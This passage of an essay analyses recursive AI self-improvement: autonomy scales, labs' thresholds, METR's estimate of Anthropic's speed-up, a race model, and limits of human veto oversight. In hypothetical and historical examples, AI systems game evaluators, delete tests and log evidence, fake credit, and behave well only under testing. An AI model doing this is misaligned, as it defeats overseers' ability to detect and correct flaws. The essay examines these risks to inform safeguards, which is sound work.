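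A system's level on the Chinese researchers' scale depends only on that division. The level leaves out how fast the improvement loop runs, how much computing power it uses, how capable the AI is and what the AI has access to, although the danger depends heavily on all four.

### A sealed experiment and a fast laboratory

Suppose a university group gives an agent two weeks on one computer, with no network connection, to write programs that solve sliding-block puzzles. The agent chooses its own practice puzzles and rewrites its procedure for finding better programs, then uses the new procedure in later rounds. This is the defining feature of Level 5. But the underlying language model never changes, the group has capped the agent's computing, and nobody outside the group uses the programs. The most likely failure is a program that exploits a fault in the scoring.

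The risk is low because of the setting, so it can rise if the setting changes. Bai and colleagues found that their agents read the work of other runs until the team isolated them. If the university group published its improver, someone could connect it to a much stronger model with internet access. The improver could then do far more damage without being any more autonomous.

At a leading laboratory working at Level 2, staff might choose every task and dataset while an AI diagnoses the current model's weaknesses, designs the fixes and runs the experiments. If this cut the time needed to produce a new model from twelve months to six, and safety testing kept its share of the schedule, eight weeks of tests would become four. An ability to break into computer systems that would have appeared in two years would appear in one, halving the time everyone else has to prepare.

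METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed with the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the research in key domains.

### The companies' thresholds

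OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for automated AI research. The table is based on The Rundown AI's summary of the frameworks in September 2026.

| Framework | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | AI research and development is fully automated. One indicator is that model generations keep arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. | Halt further development until OpenAI has defined appropriate safeguards and security controls |
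| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automated research sharply accelerates development. | Security research and comprehensive logging of internal AI development |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI could fully automate a Google team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. | Consider the risks of using the AI inside the company; the summary mentions no halt |

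These thresholds are about cost, speed and how much work AI can take over. The puzzle agent is far below all of them. The Level 2 laboratory could cross Anthropic's acceleration threshold while its staff still chose every task.

OpenAI's response is the strictest, but it may come late. If the company needs three months to confirm that the faster pace is sustained, its models will by then have made as much progress as they would in fifteen months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI also decides for itself which safeguards are good enough to end the halt.

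Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a lower bar for speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the policy's acceleration threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automation rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

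A threshold at exactly two is hard to apply when nobody can measure the speed-up precisely. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but it can determine whether the company has to act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

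The July commentary on Huxiu instead ties controls to the AI's role in research. Under its five-tier scheme, ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits. An AI that forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure needs restricted resources and compulsory outside tests, and one that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits. All experiments with full RSI require the highest safeguards and a joint international evaluation. Regulators could use this scheme to act before anyone has measured a speed-up. But if they counted the puzzle agent as full RSI, they would control it more strictly than the laboratory that had doubled its pace. A better rule would combine the AI's role with its capability, computing power and access.

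### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The fast Level 2 laboratory may already exist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

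The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

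The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

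METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Whether AI has "doubled" Anthropic's progress therefore depends partly on how much of the increase is attributed to AI.

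Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help competitors move faster. This is a legitimate reason, especially if one worries about a race, but it leaves readers dependent on METR's judgment. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot read the analysis behind this finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. The check would have helped in judging risk, because a faster laboratory is less worrying if its safety research also speeds up.

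Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up far more than the models. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. Let $s$ be the share that came from compute before the acceleration. If that part continues at its old pace and total progress doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $m$ for which

$$s + (1-s)\,m = 2$$

With $s$ at a third, $m$ is 2.5, and with $s$ at a half, it is 3. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of $m$, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR had criticised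 an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. So much of Anthropic's development is probably still at the lower levels of the Chinese researchers' scale, although the pace of that development may have doubled.

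### Why the acceleration may be overstated

Salvaggio pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to make its technology look powerful. Conitzer doubts that a company would advertise how damaging its product could be, but a technology that might transform the world can attract investors even if it frightens them. Salvaggio's point is therefore still a reason to discount Anthropic's own forecasts more heavily than METR's estimate.

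The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more specific objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the increase. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company had one doubling, and Anthropic's could simply be the effect of the same training method arriving later.

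This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are among the redacted evidence. OpenAI's next models could test the two explanations. OpenAI should see a second acceleration if AI assistance is the main cause, since its researchers have strong coding agents too. If the training method is the main cause, both companies should stay near their new pace until somebody finds another method as good.

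Faster AI research may also change everyday life more slowly than talk of an explosion suggests. Anthropic wrote in its essay on AI building itself, which Conitzer quotes, that "more intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". The battery laboratory has the same problem. But this is little reassurance about software, where tests take seconds and an attack can spread in hours.

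### Savings, limits and competition

The best argument for self-improvement is that it could make useful research much cheaper, as the Chinese researchers hope, while people keep control of what matters. An automated loop can be easier to audit than a human team because it can store every prompt, experiment and rejected change, whereas nobody has a full record of why an engineer tried one idea and dropped another.

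A laboratory can use lower costs to save money instead of developing models faster. If it halves the cost of a new model, it can build one for half the money rather than two for the old price. Building only one leaves as much time for safety testing as before. Whether a company makes that choice depends largely on its competitors.

Conitzer models this as a game between two developers. Starting RSI is worth 1 to the developer that starts it and causes expected damage $r$ to both. If the damage adds up when both start, each developer's results are:

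| | The other starts | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| Do not start | $-r$ | $0$ |

When $r$ is below 1, each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does. But if $r$ is also above one half, both end up worse off than if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an enforceable agreement would help both. When $r$ is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a developer that cares only about itself.

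The damage from two developers may not be additive, for instance if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. Once one developer has started, the other adds no risk by joining and at least gets the benefit. With $r$ above 1, it is stable either for both to start or for neither to start. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, though both would prefer a house without candles.

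The model leaves out a lot, such as the possibility that one developer is much more careful than the other. But it explains how a company could sincerely consider RSI dangerous and still pursue it. It also suggests that a company will find its veto hardest to use when a competitor is close behind.

### When people approve what they do not understand

The most serious worry about oversight is that people will still be able to refuse approval but will no longer understand enough to judge what they are approving. At an October event organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. Their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to stopping an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the participants imagined different outcomes. Some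 had in mind a much better version of today's AI, others machines that build their own factories, and others an AI that understands the world in ways humans can't. In the last case, people might be asked to approve decisions they have no way of understanding.

Oversight could fail long before that. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers will probably find it harder to contradict a highly capable AI that explains why its successor is safe.

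Others share the concern, including Tang Jie of Z.ai. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep expanding at full speed, according to Datawhale's explainer on Huxiu. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". AP (2026) reported METR's estimate amid calls for a slowdown.

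The Chinese researchers say that people can veto releases even at Level 5. How much this helps depends on the number of changes and the time available to check them. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them are harmful, and reviewers catch 80% of those. Two harmful changes get through each month. If the AI then proposes 10,000 changes a month, with 1% still harmful, and the rushed reviewers catch only half of those, 50 get through. That is 25 times as many as before, although the reviewers have the same veto.

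However, people do not need to understand every change. The bicycle shop's engineers could reject any new agent that issued improper refunds in sealed tests, even if they had no idea why it did so. This works for faults that the tests can reveal, but it works badly if an AI behaves well in tests and differently in use, or fails in a way nobody has thought of. Conitzer notes that in the past two years leading models have developed several new safety failures that people do not seem to have clearly anticipated.

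Companies could use AI to check AI, and some safety researchers want to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Conitzer welcomes AI help but objects to full automation. If people stop contributing once the automated researcher is running, building it is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without knowing what problems it will face. The objection is much weaker if people keep examining the results and can restart the research with a different system.

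A veto addresses the worry about oversight only under fairly demanding conditions. Rejection has to be the default, so that a version people cannot assess does not go into use. Waiting for people's decisions gives up some of the speed that makes RSI attractive. The veto also has to apply inside the laboratory. The Rundown AI points out that an agent that works only inside a company can shape later models before any public release. By the time people review the release, the unreleased version may already have written the training data and changed the evaluator for its successors.

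### How errors and altered goals are inherited

Suppose the bicycle shop's evaluator counts a complaint as settled if the customer does not write again within a week. In round 3, the agent tries replies so discouraging that many customers give up. The evaluator scores these replies highly, so the agent keeps them. In round 4, it uses its highest-scoring conversations as examples for the next version. By round 10, it has removed some older tests as outdated because the new replies fail them. The improvement process now favours agents that discourage customers, even though nobody told the agent to do this.

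The same thing can happen in a laboratory. A model that reports success too readily may write training examples that show other models doing the same. An improver that has to save time may skip the slowest tests, which could be the safety tests. Datawhale's explainer on Huxiu describes an early case in EURISKO, a 1981 program that changed its own rules and learned to fake contributions in the list of who had discovered what. In Meta-Rewarding, a more recent method, a model that judged its own judgments drifted towards high scores.

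Even a small chance of error per round adds up. If each round has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one flaw is about 39% after 50 rounds and 63% after 100. Later checks can remove flaws again. Let $p$ be the chance that a sound system acquires a flaw in a given round, and $q$ the chance that a flawed system is repaired. In the long run, the system is flawed for a share of the time equal to

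$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 10%, this is about 9%. If the flaw also damages the evaluator, so that $q$ falls to 1%, it rises to 50%. This is the main reason to keep one evaluator where the system cannot change it, so that a flaw can't damage the evaluator that would detect it.

Such an evaluator should compare each version with the original system as well as with its predecessor. If every version may do 1% worse than the previous one on a safety test, a system can lose about a quarter of its original score in 30 rounds without failing a single comparison. The evaluators should also be independent of the developer. For example, while reviewing Anthropic, METR discovered that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges it could lose access in future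 if it criticises redactions.

Records can help developers trace a flaw to its source. For each round, developers need to know which version was the parent, which improver and evaluator were used, where the training data came from and who approved the result. The July commentary on Huxiu calls for experiment logs that nobody can alter. Otherwise, an AI with access to its own log could remove a test and also delete the evidence that it had done so. The comprehensive logging that Anthropic plans would help if someone has time to read the logs.

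Rollback is harder than restoring an old file. If a flaw entered in round 12 and the developers find it in round 30, they have to return to version 11 and discard 19 rounds of work. They also have to restore the improver and evaluator from that time and remove any training data that the flawed versions wrote, or the flaw may return. They could save some of the work by retesting the later changes one at a time on version 11 and keeping those that still help. Rollback doesn't recall copies that have already left the laboratory or undo harm to customers. Because it is expensive, a company under pressure might prefer to patch the latest version and risk leaving the flaw in place, so the developers should agree before the first round on what kind of flaw would require a rollback.
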